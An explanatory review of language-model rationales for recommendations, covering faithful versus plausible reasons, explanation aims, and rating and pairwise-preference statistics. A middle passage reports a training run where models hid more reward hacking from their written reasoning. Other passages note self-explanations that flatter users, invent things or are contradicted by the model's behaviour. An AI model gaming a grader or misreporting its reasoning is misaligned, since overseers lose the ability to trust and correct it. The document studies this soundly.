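# Model-written reasons for AI recommendations: what human ratings and pairwise preferences show

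## What a model-written reason is and what it can be for

A recommender system is software that selects items for a person, such as films, products or places to eat. More broadly, a recommendation can be an answer or a prediction that someone may accept or reject. Many systems also show something to account for the recommendation, which researchers call an explanation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made it easy to produce a kind of explanation called a rationale, which is a set of reasons in ordinary language that a model writes for a particular person and item.

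A film service might recommend *A Quiet Place*, a 2018 horror film, to a viewer who has described their taste, and add two sentences: "You enjoy films with suspense and plot twists. This one has plenty of both." The wording is adapted from a reason written for the same film by a crowd worker, someone paid to do short tasks online, in Balog and Radlinski's experiment in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (2020). The worker had also picked the film. Balog and Radlinski deliberately gave both tasks to the same person because they wanted the real grounds for the pick, not someone else's justification for it. When a model writes the same two sentences, their connection to the pick depends on how engineers built the system.

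### Where the reason comes from

Some systems write the reason before they name the film. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so a sentence about suspense becomes part of the input the model uses to produce the title. In *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a recommender they built to work in this order. They observe that Amazon and Instagram have begun showing users reasons, but that most existing systems add the reason after the recommendation.

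Writing the reason first lets it influence the choice but does not guarantee that it will. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studied models that reason step by step before answering. On some tasks, a simple statistical probe could predict the final answer from the network's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing that activity along the direction the probe had found shifted the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, which is good evidence that the early state helped to cause the answer. A film recommender might likewise have settled on *A Quiet Place* before it writes the word "suspense". The experiments covered reasoning tasks, so they don't show how often this happens in recommendation.

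In other systems the same model recommends the film and then explains its choice. When it writes the explanation, it has the viewer's description and the film's title, but no dependable view of its own computation. Any outsider with the same description and title could also write a good reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three grounds for doubting such self-explanations: they are unlikely to come from real introspection, asking a model for reasons may alter the decision it is explaining, and models sometimes flatter the user or invent things in coherent prose.

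Self-explanations do carry some information about what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could predict a given model's behavior better after seeing its explanation of itself. The explanations helped for every model in the main comparison, though even for the best ones they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. In one serious failure, a model explained its choice in a dilemma involving pedestrians, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. A viewer with one film and one reason can't tell whether the reason is informative or misleading.

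In the remaining arrangement, a conventional recommender picks the film and a language model describes the pick. Conventional recommenders mostly rely on collaborative filtering, which finds patterns in who watched what. Such a system may have no representation of suspense. The language model has access only to what engineers pass to it, perhaps the title and the viewing history, and infers a reason that fits them. Some designs pass on more. XRec, one of two such systems that *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) describes, gives the language model signals from the collaborative filtering itself.

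A language model that explains another system's recommendation starts with the least information about what caused it, but its explanation may be the easiest to check because researchers can examine the recommender separately. For repeat purchases, *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* compares the features a language model cites, such as how often or how recently someone bought a product, with the signals that matter to several trained ranking systems.

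In *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models*, Said (2024) concludes that model-written reasons tend to justify a recommendation from the user's point of view and rarely analyse the algorithm. Balog and Radlinski make the same distinction between an honest account of the mechanism and a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with it. Said had little evidence, since a search covering the two years after ChatGPT's launch returned 232 papers, only six of which used a language model to explain recommendations.

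### How the reason reaches the reader

Reasons most often appear beside the recommended item. One example is Amazon's old line about what other customers also bought. Tintarev and Masthoff point out in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* that this line is transparent, because it shows the data behind the suggestion. A reason such as "It is a funny comedy" may help a viewer more, even though it reveals nothing about how the system chose.

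A service can also wait to give the reason until the viewer asks. The viewer might type "why this one?" and then "is it gory?". Hernandez Bocanegra reports in a dissertation on explanation through conversation that such exchanges can improve users' ratings of the explanation and of the system's transparency and trustworthiness.

Most reasons give only points in the item's favor. Tintarev and Masthoff propose a form that can also include points against it, such as "you might (not) like this item because". The reason for *A Quiet Place*, for example, could add that the film has very little spoken dialogue. A system can also show a number with the words. The film site MovieLens showed every film with a row of stars predicting how much the user would like it. A confidence figure estimates how likely that prediction is to be right, and a system can show either one, both or neither. Each of these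 choices changes the information a reader gets, so two experiments on "explanations" may have tested quite different things.

### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the recommendation. An explanation can easily be high in one and low in the other.

Suppose the service ranked *A Quiet Place* first because people who had finished the same three comedies as this viewer often watched it next. A language model then reads the viewer's profile and writes the sentences about suspense and plot twists. That reason is unfaithful because suspense played no part in the choice. It is still plausible, and it may even be true if the viewer enjoys suspense and the film provides it. The service could instead print the real cause: "Viewers who finished the same three comedies as you often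 watched this next." That reason is faithful, but most people will find it a strange reason to watch a horror film.

A reason can be faithful to the system but factually wrong. This happens, for example, when the catalogue wrongly labels a film as full of twists, the recommender relies on that label, and the reason cites the twists.

Someone who sees only the profile, the title and the two sentences can judge plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the system itself, such as deleting the line about suspense from the profile, running the recommender again, and checking whether *A Quiet Place* still comes first. As *From Plausible to Actionable* notes, a language model can give different outputs and explanations for identical inputs, so the tester needs many runs to separate the effect of the deletion from chance.

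Reasoning that a model writes as it works can also leave out what it did, and training can make the omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of the model's safety report. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any product, in which training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant,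 which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

The mechanism in that run matters for rationales too, although the run didn't involve recommending films. A company that trains a model to write reasons that readers rate highly also puts pressure on the text, and readers' ratings don't reward the model for mentioning the three comedies.

### Seven aims, and where they collide

Whether an unfaithful reason is a bad one depends partly on what the reason is for. Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims an explanation can serve, and recommender systems research has largely adopted their list.

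| Aim | What the explanation should do | For the viewer offered *A Quiet Place* |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | They learn that the service matched the film to their own description of their taste |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | They see "plot twists" and can object that they never cared for them |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | They become readier to take the next suggestion |
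| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | They watch the film if they would enjoy it and skip it if they would not |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | They press play, whether or not they would enjoy it |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | They decide in seconds, without looking up reviews |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | They find choosing a film less of a chore |

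Of these aims, persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict most obviously. To measure effectiveness, Tintarev and Masthoff ask a person to rate an item after reading the explanation, then try the item and rate it again. The closer the two ratings, the better the explanation prepared the person for the item. Suppose a viewer gives *A Quiet Place* five stars after reading the two-sentence reason and three stars after watching it, a gap of two stars. The reason persuaded the viewer but prepared them poorly for the film. If it had mentioned the scarce dialogue, the viewer might have given the film three stars at first, and might have picked something else. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) states that persuasiveness mainly benefits sellers and content creators, and that it does not depend on honesty about the model.

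A misleading reason of this kind can contain only true statements. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, warn that a model trained to suit individual users may emphasise an item's strengths and leave out its faults. Across four studies, Tintarev and Masthoff found that choosing which features to mention according to each person's interests made people worse at judging films and cameras, when they had expected it to help. The tailoring may still have pleased people more.

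Transparency and trust can also conflict. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that transparency can reduce trust when it reveals something undesirable. For example, users might trust a service less if it told them it was showing a film because the studio had paid. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found that transparency was the most frequent purpose in the research literature, followed by effectiveness, and that interest in persuasion grew as researchers turned to online shopping.

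Raters, however, hardly separate these aims. Balog and Radlinski had crowd workers write reasons, each with one of the seven aims in mind, and then asked the people who received the recommendations to score each reason on all seven. Scores for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were correlated, while transparency and scrutability were somewhat less tied to the rest. When people saw one film at a time, reasons written to persuade averaged 2.86 out of 4 for persuasiveness, while reasons written to help people decide well averaged 3.27 on the same question. With about thirty ratings in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Even a plain synopsis, which contained nothing about the viewer, scored 3.12 for persuasiveness and 3.16 for effectiveness, and it fell clearly short of the best reasons only on transparency.

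One explanation is that people cannot judge a reason's effectiveness when they read it. The question was whether the reason helped them determine how well they would like the film. In roughly half of the cases, the person had not seen the film and could not yet know whether they would like it, while in the other half they had already seen it and knew. Tintarev and Masthoff avoided such questions because an opinion about helpfulness may overlap with satisfaction, and a measure taken before people try the item may overlap with persuasion.

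### Predicting a choice, narrating it and explaining it

A rationale is also a claim about the viewer. "You enjoy films with suspense" suggests why this person would choose *A Quiet Place*, which is a different question from why the system ranked it first. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, addresses claims about why people choose as they do and separates three achievements that researchers often treat as one.

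Decision prediction means forecasting the choice correctly, and the evidence for it is that the viewer watched the film the model predicted. Rationale generation means producing a coherent and believable account of the choice, and readers' judgements are the proper evidence for it. Decision explanation, in Wang's strict sense, means giving an account that matches what actually produced or shaped the choice. Neither a correct forecast nor a believable account establishes this, and Wang argues that the two together do not either, because a system could predict the choice well and then write a persuasive reason for it. Such a system could forecast that the viewer will pick *A Quiet Place*, attach a sentence about suspense, and pass both tests even if the viewer chose the film for a favourite actor.

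Wang says that to earn the stronger credit, researchers should state which cause they mean, show that a mere narrator would fail their test, choose evidence that suits the cause, and limit the claim to the setting they studied. In Wang's example, if a model's explanation for people's choices about gambles is that losses weigh on them more than gains, researchers should change what counts as a loss and see whether choices shift as the explanation implies. For the film, they could offer the viewer equally suspenseful films without the actor, and films with the actor but little suspense.

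Two of the objections Wang considers bear directly on recommendations. The first is that people also misreport their own reasons. In experiments on choice blindness, participants gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly swapped. Wang takes this as grounds for caution about all such reports, human or machine. The second is that a rationale may explain enough if it helps someone understand a recommendation, contest it or act on it. Wang accepts this for reasons addressed to users and denies only that such reasons amount to a scientific account of the decision.

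That concession seems right. A viewer deciding how to spend an evening may not need to know about the three comedies. But anyone who defends rationales on the ground that they help people then has to show that they do, and a high plausibility rating cannot show that.

Experiments on rationales therefore test one or more of three things. The first is whether people like the reason, measured by how highly they rate it or whether they pick it over another. The second is whether it changes what they do, for example whether viewers who read the two sentences press play more often than viewers who saw only the title. The third is whether it helps them judge the recommendation. For a film, researchers can't tell until the viewer has watched it. Where a recommendation is simply right or wrong, they can count how often people decide correctly with the reason and without it.

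## How ratings and pairwise choices are collected and analysed

Asking people whether they like a reason is the easiest of the three tests to run. A researcher shows them the reason, asks a question and pays them a small fee. What the answers mean depends on who gave them, exactly what the question was about, and how the researcher combined them.

### A rating task from recruitment to result

For their film experiment, Balog and Radlinski hired people through a large crowdsourcing platform, accepting only workers in the United States with an approval rate above 98% on past tasks. These workers described the films they liked and disliked, in at least 150 characters each, and named three favourites and three films they hated. After removing poor replies, the researchers had 240 people.

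The 702 workers who wrote the reasons had to imagine a friend about to take a flight and choose what to recommend from a list of 20 films. Small changes in the instructions affected the votes. In a pilot where the aim was transparency, reasons written to show "your reasoning when deciding to recommend this movie" won 58% of the votes, and reasons written to explain "how you decided to recommend this movie" won 42%. In the main experiment, other workers voted for the best reason for each person and aim. Only the winning reasons were scored, and they are probably better than what a typical worker wrote.

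The film watchers then came back to rate what others had written for them. Each saw a summary of their own tastes, a film and the reason given for recommending it, followed by seven statements in random order, one for each aim. They answered each statement with "not at all", "slightly", "moderately" or "a great deal".

The wording of a question determines what the person is judging. A relevance question is about the item, and the closest one here was "Would you watch it?", which was for people who had not seen the film. A usefulness question is about the reason, such as the effectiveness statement that the explanation "helps me to determine how well I will like this movie". The persuasiveness statement, "makes me want to watch this movie", is about both, so a viewer who can't stand horror may give a low score to even a good reason for *A Quiet Place*.

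Even when the questions were about the reason, people's answers reflected their opinions of the film. People thought well of 69% of the recommended films, and the reasons for those films scored much higher than the reasons for the rest. Scores also differed between films that people had seen and films they had not, and Balog and Radlinski advise researchers to use only unseen films. Anyone comparing two ways of writing reasons should also test both on the same film.

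Careless answers are hard to detect in such surveys because opinions have no correct answer. Some researchers add an attention check, such as an instruction to choose "slightly". Balog and Radlinski used seven reversed statements, such as "does not help me make a decision about this item", so that anyone who picked the top answer every time would contradict themselves. They excluded people whose answers to a statement and its reverse disagreed by more than one point at least three times, and people who finished in under a minute. They also required everyone to write a comment on how to improve the explanation. Of the 240 participants, 107 gave valid answers.

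The reversed statements also help check whether people answer related questions consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, ranged from 0.67 for scrutability to 0.86 for persuasiveness, where 1 is perfect. The filter for contradictions raised these values by about 0.07.

Scores for all seven aims were correlated with one another, especially those for effectiveness and efficiency. The correlations stayed about the same whether or not people liked the film, so a tendency to give high marks to anything attached to a film they liked is unlikely to be the whole cause. Balog and Radlinski suggest that a text of one or two hundred characters is too short to serve one aim without serving the others. To save money, they propose asking only about satisfaction, which best predicted the other scores, and about the two more distinct aims, transparency and scrutability. The drawback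 for anyone interested in good decisions is that this replaces a question about choosing well with one about being pleased.

Balog and Radlinski also tried showing three films at once, each with its reason. For each of the seven scores, they compared every other kind of text with the highest-scoring kind, making 49 comparisons in all. Of these, 20 were statistically significant when people saw one film at a time, but only 7 were when they saw three. Showing one film is the more sensitive design, though some of the differences it detects may come from the film rather than the text.

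### Why a rating of 4 is not simply a number

Balog and Radlinski reported average scores, which assumes that the steps of a scale are evenly spaced, but ordinal ratings give only the order of the steps. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that a researcher could renumber the steps of a five-point scale 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information, though the averages would change.

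Suppose four people rate one reason for *A Quiet Place* 4, 4, 4, 4, and four others rate a second reason 5, 5, 5, 1. Both means are 4, so comparing means shows no difference. Cliff's delta uses only the order of the ratings. It compares every rating in one group with every rating in the other, here 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The second reason is rated higher in 12 pairs, because each of its three 5s is higher than all four 4s, and lower in the other 4.

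Cliff's delta = (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5 in favour of the second reason

Delta runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group tends to rate higher. Here it stays at 0.5 however the steps are renumbered, as long as their order is kept, but the two means may no longer be equal. Numbering the top step 6 would raise the second reason's mean to 4.75, and numbering the bottom step −3 instead would lower it to 3, while the first reason's mean would stay at 4.

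Delta also has a weakness, since it would be the same if the lone 1 were a 3. The people running the service may care a great deal that one reader found a reason worthless, so a report should show how many raters chose each point on the scale. Eight ratings are also far too few to draw any conclusions about either reason.

Even with more data, the choice of method can change the conclusion. Liddell and Kruschke show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating ordinal ratings as evenly spaced can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. A reversal can happen when opinions of one reason are higher overall but more divided than opinions of another. People who like the first reason can't rate it above 5, however much they like it, while people who dislike it can rate it as low as 1. Its mean can then fall below that of a reason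 everyone finds fairly good.

Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ratings does not solve the problem. Others defend such averages, and Syiem and Velloso describe the dispute as unresolved, although researchers largely agree that ratings from a single question need an ordinal method. Balog and Radlinski averaged the ratings for each statement and its reverse, so the dispute applies to their scores.

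Syiem and Velloso examined the statistical tests in 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. Of 309 tests that compared two conditions, 84 were t tests, which compare means, and 61 were Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. Many researchers regard the signed-rank test as safe for ordinal data, but it subtracts one rating from the other before ranking the differences, so it also depends on the spacing between scale points. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, for two separate groups, doesn't depend on the spacing because it ranks the ratings directly, but it can miss some real differences.

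Syiem and Velloso recommend the cumulative link model instead. It assumes that a continuous opinion lies behind each rating and that a series of cut-points divides this opinion into the steps of the scale. In a common form, for each step k below the top:

log [ P(rating ≤ k) / P(rating > k) ] = θₖ − βx

Here x is 0 for people who saw the first reason and 1 for people who saw the second, θₖ is the cut-point between step k and the next, and β is how far the second reason shifts opinion upward. The data determine the cut-points, so the steps can be any width. This simple form assumes that opinions of the two reasons are equally spread out, which ratings like 5, 5, 5, 1 would put in doubt. A "mixed" version adds a term for each rater, because some people rate everything generously. Only ten analyses in the CHI sample used a cumulative link model of either kind.

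### How far raters agree

A clear average can come from raters who share no standard at all. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far they agree beyond chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If two people each judge ten reasons as useful or not useful and agree on eight, the observed disagreement is 0.2. If half of their 20 judgements were "useful", two judgements drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19) = 0.53, and alpha is 0.62. If 18 of the 20 were "useful", the probability is 0.19, and alpha falls to −0.06. The raters agreed on eight of the ten reasons in both cases, but in the second they could have agreed as often by calling nearly every reason useful without reading them.

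For ordinal ratings, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts less than one between 1 and 5. The weight depends on how many of the ratings given lie between the two values, so the calculation does not assume that the points on the scale are equally spaced.

A low alpha can mean careless raters or a vague question, but it can also mean that people have different opinions. Raters should agree on whether a reason gets the director's name wrong, but they need not agree on whether it makes them want to see the film. Balog and Radlinski's design ruled out calculating this kind of agreement because each person judged reasons written for them alone. A high alpha doesn't show that raters are right, because the same fluent sentence can mislead all of them.

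### Choosing between two versions

In a pairwise comparison the rater only has to say which of two versions is better, so the spacing of a scale never comes up. Suppose a researcher shows *A Quiet Place* and other films with a reason and without one, and 116 of 200 choices favour the version with the reason. That is 58%. If people had no preference, the expected number would be 100, and the usual test gives:

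z = (116 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 16 / 7.07 = 2.26

The p-value is about 0.02, which means that a split at least this uneven would turn up about 2% of the time by chance.

This calculation treats the 200 choices as independent. If 20 raters made 10 choices each, the choices probably are not independent, because someone who likes reading reasons will tend to favour them every time. If the correlation between choices by the same rater is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, called the design effect. The 200 choices then carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. As a result, z falls to 2.26 / √1.9 = 1.64 and p rises to about 0.10, so the result is no longer conclusive. Using only a few films causes the same problem, since choices about the same film also tend to be similar.

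With more than two versions, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version a strength β:

P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / [exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)]

In the model, the difference between two versions' strengths equals the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. A win rate of 58% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32. If A beats B and B beats C by that much, the gaps add up, and the model predicts that A beats C about two times in three. Because it places all versions on one line, the model can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The strengths are also relative, so adding 5 to every one of them changes no prediction, and they can't show whether the winner among five reasons is good or only better than four poor ones.

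Analysts can count ties in different ways, and the choice changes the win rate. If the version with a reason wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30, its win rate is 40% when ties count as non-wins, 55% when each tie counts as half a win, and about 57% when ties are excluded.

| What the researcher does with ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as not winning | 40 / 100 | 40% |
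| Gives each side half a win | (40 + 15) / 100 | 55% |
| Leaves them out | 40 / 70 | 57% |

The same data could be reported as a defeat or a comfortable win, depending on how ties are treated. The evidence is weak, since 40 wins against 30 losses gives a z of only 1.2. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately avoids this problem, whereas forcing everyone to choose hides how many people saw no difference.

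### The case for pairs

In an early example from shopping, *Model-agnostic vs. Model-intrinsic Interpretability for Explainable Product Search*, Ai and Ramasamy (2021) compared two kinds of explanation for why a search engine had returned a product. One kind came from the weights the search model had used, and the other from a separate step that looked for a plausible link between the shopper and the product. Earlier studies had asked workers for a score on a five-point scale. Ai and Ramasamy used pairwise comparison instead because research on search engines had found preferences more robust and reliable than scores for single results, though they did not test whether this held for explanations.

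Three workers judged each of 101 electronics purchases from Amazon data. They saw the product, the query, the shopper's recent purchases and two groups of explanations, labelled A and B at random. They could choose A, B, both or none. One question was about "usefulness", which here meant attracting the shopper to buy. Among the seven aims, this is persuasiveness.

The explanations from the model's own weights won on informativeness by 55% to 37% and on satisfaction by 51% to 35%, but lost on usefulness by 43% to 47%. The rest were ties. Leaving out ties, the z values are about 2.0, 1.8 and −0.4, so only the lead on informativeness reaches the conventional threshold, and barely. The workers also hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance, was 0.10 for informativeness, 0.11 for satisfaction and −0.03 for usefulness. Ai and Ramasamy attribute the last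 figure to attraction being subjective while the other two questions are objective, but kappas of 0.10 and 0.11 give that contrast little support. The winning explanations also contained a percentage, such as "retrieved 50% because" of brands the shopper often buys, and workers may have preferred them for including a number.

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and a language model then writes an answer that cites them. For each of 65 topics, the researchers had six answers of about 250 words, three written by people and three by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They paired these answers, with some pairs in both orders, to make 1,352 comparisons. Five workers judged each comparison on seven dimensions, giving 47,320 judgements.

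Gienapp and colleagues recruited 420 people on the platform Prolific, all with English as their main language, at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 99%. These workers compared pairs of responses by answering short, concrete questions, such as which one "is easier to follow" or "looks at more aspects of the topic". They could give a neutral answer to every question except the one about overall quality. Each questionnaire had 15 pairs and paid $5.50, and the researchers rejected any completed in under ten minutes.

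Even with this screening, Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.19. The researchers found two causes. Some workers were unreliable, and removing roughly the quarter with the lowest estimated competence raised the average to 0.41. About a fifth of the pairs were also so similar that no majority formed on most dimensions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and couldn't agree either, but they used the neutral answer more often than the crowd workers, who tended to avoid it and so turned near-ties into disagreements.

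As a check on the method, other workers rated 47 of the answers one at a time on four-step scales. After the same correction for competence, alpha was only 0.21. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparisons cost more than single ratings but are much more reliable. The competence estimates depend on how well a worker's answers match everyone else's, so removing low scorers is bound to raise agreement somewhat. Both methods received the same correction, so the gap between them is still informative, although the check with single ratings was small.

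The preferences were reliable, but they did not cover factual correctness or consistency with outside sources. Gienapp and colleagues left these out because judging them would have required close comparison with the documents. Workers gave the model's answers a mean grade of 4.2 out of 6 for overall quality and the human ones 2.8. They also preferred bulleted lists, at 4.1, to essays, at 3.4, so both layout and substance affected the result. GPT-4o, tried as a judge in place of the workers, agreed with them little more than chance would predict.

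### A better reason, or better than no reason

Asking people to choose between two or more reasons, as in the five-way test with Google Maps recommendations, shows which reason they prefer but not whether it is better than giving the recommendation alone. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, says a condition without explanations is especially important when it is unclear whether explanations have any effect, and leaves comparisons of different content until afterwards.

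A study that compares only explanation formats can miss the effect of having an explanation at all. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations for Bayesian optimisation, a method that proposes which setting to try next. People reported more trust in the system with an explanation than without one, but pictures, rules and ordinary language did not differ significantly among 213 participants. Explanations do not always raise trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals. Median trust in a pancake-making robot was 3.33 with no explanation and 3.17 with a full one, and for a search-and-rescue system it was 3.5 and 3. Neither difference was statistically significant.

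When people prefer the version with a reason, the cause may be something other than the reason's content, such as the version's length. Balog and Radlinski's plain synopses, which scored well, could run to 500 characters, while the reasons averaged between 100 and 200, so the synopses may have scored well because they gave people more information. Researchers can hold length roughly constant, as Gienapp and colleagues did by setting a target of 250 words.

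Raters may also favour whichever version they see first, or tire and stop reading. Randomising the order spreads any position bias evenly over both versions, and showing some pairs in both orders lets researchers measure it. Gienapp and colleagues showed 377 pairs in both orders. Combining the two orders would have lowered agreement if workers had favoured the first answer, but alpha was 0.18 and 0.20 for the separate orders and 0.18 for both together. Agreement was also nearly the same in the first and second halves of the questionnaires, so fatigue seems to have had little effect.

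The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that any text works if it appears where a reason belongs. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the classic experiment. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine, just before they paid, and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", and some heard "because I have to make copies". Langer and colleagues called this last kind of reason placebic information, because it has the form of a reason but tells the listener nothing new.

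| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour (fewer pages than the other person) | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour (more pages than the other person) | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond by habit to the form of a request when little is at stake, but pay attention to its content when agreeing would inconvenience them. By analogy, a line such as "We recommend this film because we think you should watch it" might be enough to persuade someone to watch a trailer, but perhaps not to buy a ticket.

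The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates that the 33-point gain for small favours has a standard error of about 14 points. The difference between small and large favours, on which the theory depends, is also 33 points, with a standard error of 19. In 1985 the psychologist Folkes ran similar experiments, with somewhat different wording, and did not reproduce the result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindless and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the popular one that any "because" will do. The design is still valuable because it separates the effect of having a reason from the effect of its content.

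Researchers have since used empty, or "placebic", explanations to test AI systems. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several such studies. In one, placebic explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. In another, they raised trust only when people believed a human had written them. In the paper's own work on chess puzzles, people did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones, so content can matter when there is something to learn.

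Studies of model-written explanations can use a more demanding placebo, which is a well-written explanation of the wrong case. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants classified the size of a prediction model's error. Everyone saw the data and numbers showing how much each feature had contributed. Some also read a model-written explanation of the case, and others read one written for a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong one, and these differences were well within chance. Mean confidence rose from 3.81 with no text to 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one, though only the first increase was clearly significant. The results do not rule out a real benefit, because the study's estimate is that the right text could have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.68 to 2.28.

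### What counts as aiding judgement

A reason aids judgement if people judge a recommendation better with it than without it. When a question has a correct answer, the basic measure is the difference in decision accuracy:

accuracy with recommendation and reason − accuracy with recommendation alone

Both groups must see the recommendation, since otherwise the effect of the reason can't be separated from the effect of the AI's answer. Even then, accuracy can rise without people getting better at spotting the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and people accept 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. They will be correct 62% of the time. If adding a reason raises acceptance to 90% for right and wrong answers alike, they will be correct 66% of the time, but their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong will fall from 20% to 10%. Researchers therefore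 need to report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

For matters of taste, researchers measure the gap between a person's ratings of an item before and after trying it. Later researchers adopted this measure from Bilgic and Mooney's 2005 paper *Explaining Recommendations*, which contrasts satisfaction with promotion. A helpful reason should leave a smaller gap than the item's title alone does.

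The average gap between expected and actual ratings can mislead because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If one viewer expects five stars and gives three, while another expects two and gives four, their gaps of +2 and −2 average to zero, although both viewers were badly prepared. Averaging the size of the gaps, ignoring direction, gives 2. The signed average is still useful because a positive value shows that the reasons oversell the films on average. Both averages assume that stars are evenly spaced, so it also helps to count how many people rated the film lower than they expected, higher, or the same.

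The experimenter also has to have people try the item regardless of what they expected of it. If viewers watch only the films whose reasons persuaded them, the experimenter won't learn about good films that a reason made sound dull.

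## Two early tests: a game-playing agent and GPT-3

Researchers were asking people to judge machine-written reasons before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Two experiments, from 2019 and 2021, used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But both show how much a score depends on the text that raters see beside it.

### Reasons for a frog's moves

In the arcade game Frogger, a player steers a frog across a busy road and then over a river by jumping between floating logs. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a program trained on the game to give a reason for each of an agent's moves in the words a human player might use. The researchers stated that such a reason need not reveal how the agent chose the move. They wanted reasons that a non-expert could follow in real time, and accepted that these would be less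 accurate.

To collect examples, the researchers had 60 people play online while thinking aloud. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and switched on the player's microphone. Speech recognition turned the spoken reason into text, which the player could correct on the spot and again during a replay at the end. Players who repeated a move could press a button to reuse their last reason. This produced more than 2,000 moves paired with reasons.

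The generator was a small neural network of a type then common in machine translation. Its input was the state of the game as a string of symbols, along with the frog's position, last move and remaining lives, and its output was an English sentence. Ehsan and colleagues built two versions. The focused-view version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, about as much as a program needs to play well. The complete-view version received the whole board, but the researchers replaced each square with a dummy value 20% of the time to keep the network from learning accidental patterns. When the frog moved one step to the right, the focused-view explanation mentioned cars to the left and in front. The complete-view explanation included "I moved right to be more centered" and added that this gave more time to react to cars from either side.

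The researchers then showed 128 people five short videos, each of a single move with three reasons for it. The first reason came from the generator, with half the participants seeing the focused version and half the complete one. The second was an exemplary human reason that three researchers had unanimously picked as the best for that move. The third was chosen at random from the whole collection. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each reason made them confident in the character's ability, looked human-made, adequately justified the move, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

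Both versions of the generator beat the random reasons on all four dimensions, and the exemplary reasons beat both versions. The researchers acknowledge that beating random reasons is a low bar, because a random reason may mention objects that are not on the screen.

The ratings measured plausibility. Even the statement about understanding measured only whether people felt they understood, and some participants judged it by whether they would have given the same reason themselves. The experiment could not have tested whether the reasons were faithful to a program's decisions, because human players made the moves in the videos.

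### A good reason beside a better rival

Both groups saw the same exemplary reasons, but the group that saw them beside complete-view rationales rated them lower. Ehsan and colleagues think people rated the reasons relative to one another, since each video came with three at once. A good human reason would then stand out more beside a thin rationale than beside a fuller one. Overall ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.79), which makes it less likely that one group was simply harsher.

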